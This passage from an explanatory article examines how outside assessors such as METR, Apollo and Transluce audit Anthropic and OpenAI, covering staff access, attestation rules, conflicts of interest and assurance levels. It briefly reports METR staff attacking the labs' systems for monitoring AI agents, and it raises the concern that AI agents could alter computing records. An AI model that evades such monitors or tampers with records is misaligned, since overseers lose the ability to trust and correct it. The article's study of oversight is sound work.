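Assessors also depend on staff because there is so much material to review. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Krell sells security services, so he may have an interest in larger audits, but the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack also had more material than they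 could read. A safety employee who knows where the problems are can save an assessor weeks. Von Arx said similarly of interviews that employees "tell you what you're missing".

### Which employees can talk

Anthropic tells staff to treat METR's people much like colleagues. OpenAI handles contact between staff and assessors more formally. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the two discuss anything of substance. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but an employee with a complaint about her manager may not want the company to know she asked for a meeting.

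Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, a step the agreement calls "attestation". If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

OpenAI has some good reasons for requiring assessors to confirm employees' claims before publishing them. Employees can be mistaken or know only part of a story, and some will have grudges. Confirmation protects the company from rumours and makes the final report more reliable. A published refusal to confirm a claim is also informative, but readers will not know what to conclude from it, because OpenAI could be refusing for reasons of secrecy.

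The rule is harder on the employee. Suppose she tells Apollo that half the tests were missing, and Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm it. If only four people on the approved list knew about the tests, OpenAI can probably guess who spoke. Apollo could protect her by asking for the logs instead, since a finding based on records needs no attestation. But this works only for problems that leave records, and doubts about a test's quality often leave none.

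Whether interviews reveal a serious problem depends heavily on how the interviewees are chosen and whether they are afraid to speak. Suppose that 100 people work on a model, 10 of them know about such a problem, and an assessor interviews 12.

- If the assessor chooses the 12 at random and everybody answers honestly, there is a 74% chance that at least one of them reveals the problem.
- If each of the ten would mention it with a probability of only 30%, the chance falls to 31%.
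- If the company leaves all ten off its approved list, the chance is zero, however honest the other 90 are.

The last case can happen without the company planning it. Managers who draw up a list naturally suggest people who can explain the work well, and those people may be the most satisfied with how it is going.

OpenAI dismissed three researchers over their handling of information weeks before these rules appeared, so its staff have more reason than Anthropic's to be careful. Clear rules that list who may talk could help the employees on the list, who at least know the company allows it. Everyone else mostly learns from the list that an unapproved conversation is risky.

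### The assessors' own incentives

More than 100 AI researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on 18 September calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. AFP reported that they set three minimum conditions. AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator. The evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* attributes the letter to a group of evaluators, who have a commercial or professional interest in keeping large consulting firms out of the field.

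Accenture has trouble meeting the second condition. It has run a joint business group with Anthropic since the two announced a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. Anthropic also pays for the evaluation directly, and AFP says it justified this by the importance and urgency of the work. In the long term, Anthropic wants a shared fund or governments to provide the money. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic expects evaluators to be independent of the developer, for example by holding no shares in it and taking no funding from it. Accenture doesn't appear to meet that standard, unless Anthropic applies it only to some tiers.

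Accenture is also large enough to withstand a dispute with Anthropic. It reports revenue of about $70 billion for the 2025 financial year, from some 9,000 clients, so Anthropic's evaluation fee is probably a small part of its income. But a partner whose own results depend on the Anthropic account could lose a great deal by publishing a harsh report, even if the firm as a whole would lose little.

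METR has fewer financial ties. It says it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. In August METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in funding commitments in six months. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR answers that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. This answer doesn't address friendship, which Tirole thought could influence a supervisor as much as money could.

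It is less clear whether OpenAI pays Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's assignment looked much like contract work for OpenAI. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI's interest shows how quickly an assessor could become part of the company it assesses.

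Even an unpaid assessor needs access, and the companies decide who gets it. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after its current review. OpenAI intends to give Transluce broader access in 2027, after its first six weeks. Starting with a small project and expanding it if the work is good is sensible, but both assessors know as they write their first reports that the company will read them before deciding on the next stage. This gives them an incentive to please the company, even if nobody mentions a reward.

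Assessors therefore face similar temptations to employees, but weaker ones. A safety employee who angers an executive can lose her salary, shares and professional circle at once, whereas a METR researcher who angers Anthropic still has a job and can move to another project. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so no single company controls all its access. An assessor's value to the public also depends on its reputation for honesty, and other companies and funders would have little use for one that had covered up a serious problem.

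The way companies select assessors may be a bigger problem than dishonesty by individual assessors. Suppose ten assessors are all honest but differ in how much evidence they need before calling a risk serious. If companies invite back those who found less to worry about, the assessors who need the least evidence will gradually disappear from the field, even though nobody has changed a finding to please anyone. The open letter's conditions would not prevent this, but a rule that someone other than the company chooses the assessor would.

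The record so far does not suggest that METR holds back. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents, and another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses, and METR published an account of each. When METR (2026) revised its review of Anthropic's February risk report to reflect changes it expected in that report, it published both versions and listed the differences. This lets readers see whether an assessor has softened its view after talking to the company. However, reporting a technical weakness is fairly safe because the company can fix it and take some credit. Reporting that an executive had ignored a warning would be a harder test of METR's candor.

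### What stronger assurance would require

In January 2026, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, and colleagues proposed a scale for judging such arrangements. Their paper *Frontier AI Auditing* defines auditing as a third party using secure access to non-public information to rigorously check a developer's safety and security claims, and to check its systems and practices against relevant standards. The scale has four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from audits of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

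Most of the autumn's arrangements look closer to the bottom of that scale. Apollo and Transluce have weeks or months, and they rely on people and documents that OpenAI supplies. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is closer to continuous auditing, because its staff can follow the company's work as it happens and examine practices as well as models. But it still mostly relies on Anthropic's good faith, since METR might never learn of a damaging discussion that Anthropic kept out of the systems METR can see.

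To guard against deception, an assessor would need to rely less on what the company chooses to show. In the Friday example he would pick the release himself, without notice, and compare the test report with computing records that the developer could not edit. He would also have to check that nobody, including the AI agents that produced the records, had altered them. And he would need to speak privately with whichever employees he chose.

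Deeper access also creates security risks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for public AI models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. An assessor with copies of unreleased models or source code would be a far more attractive target, so companies have good reason to keep such material on their own premises. OpenAI's protocols include a secure on-site environment, and a company can provide one without limiting which employees the assessor meets.

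Testing would still have problems even if assessors had better access. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether results apply outside the specific settings in which researchers test a model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that results become less reliable as assessors move from a single model to systems of many AI agents. An assessor can therefore be quite sure that a company ran its tests and reported the results honestly, but still be unsure what those results mean for safety.

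Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. Those inspectors work for a public authority, and a bank cannot choose them or ask them to leave. Embedded assessors have no such protection, because the programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary. An assessor that reported a serious failure could lose its access at the next renewal, and the safety staff who had spoken to it would still work at the company after it had gone.
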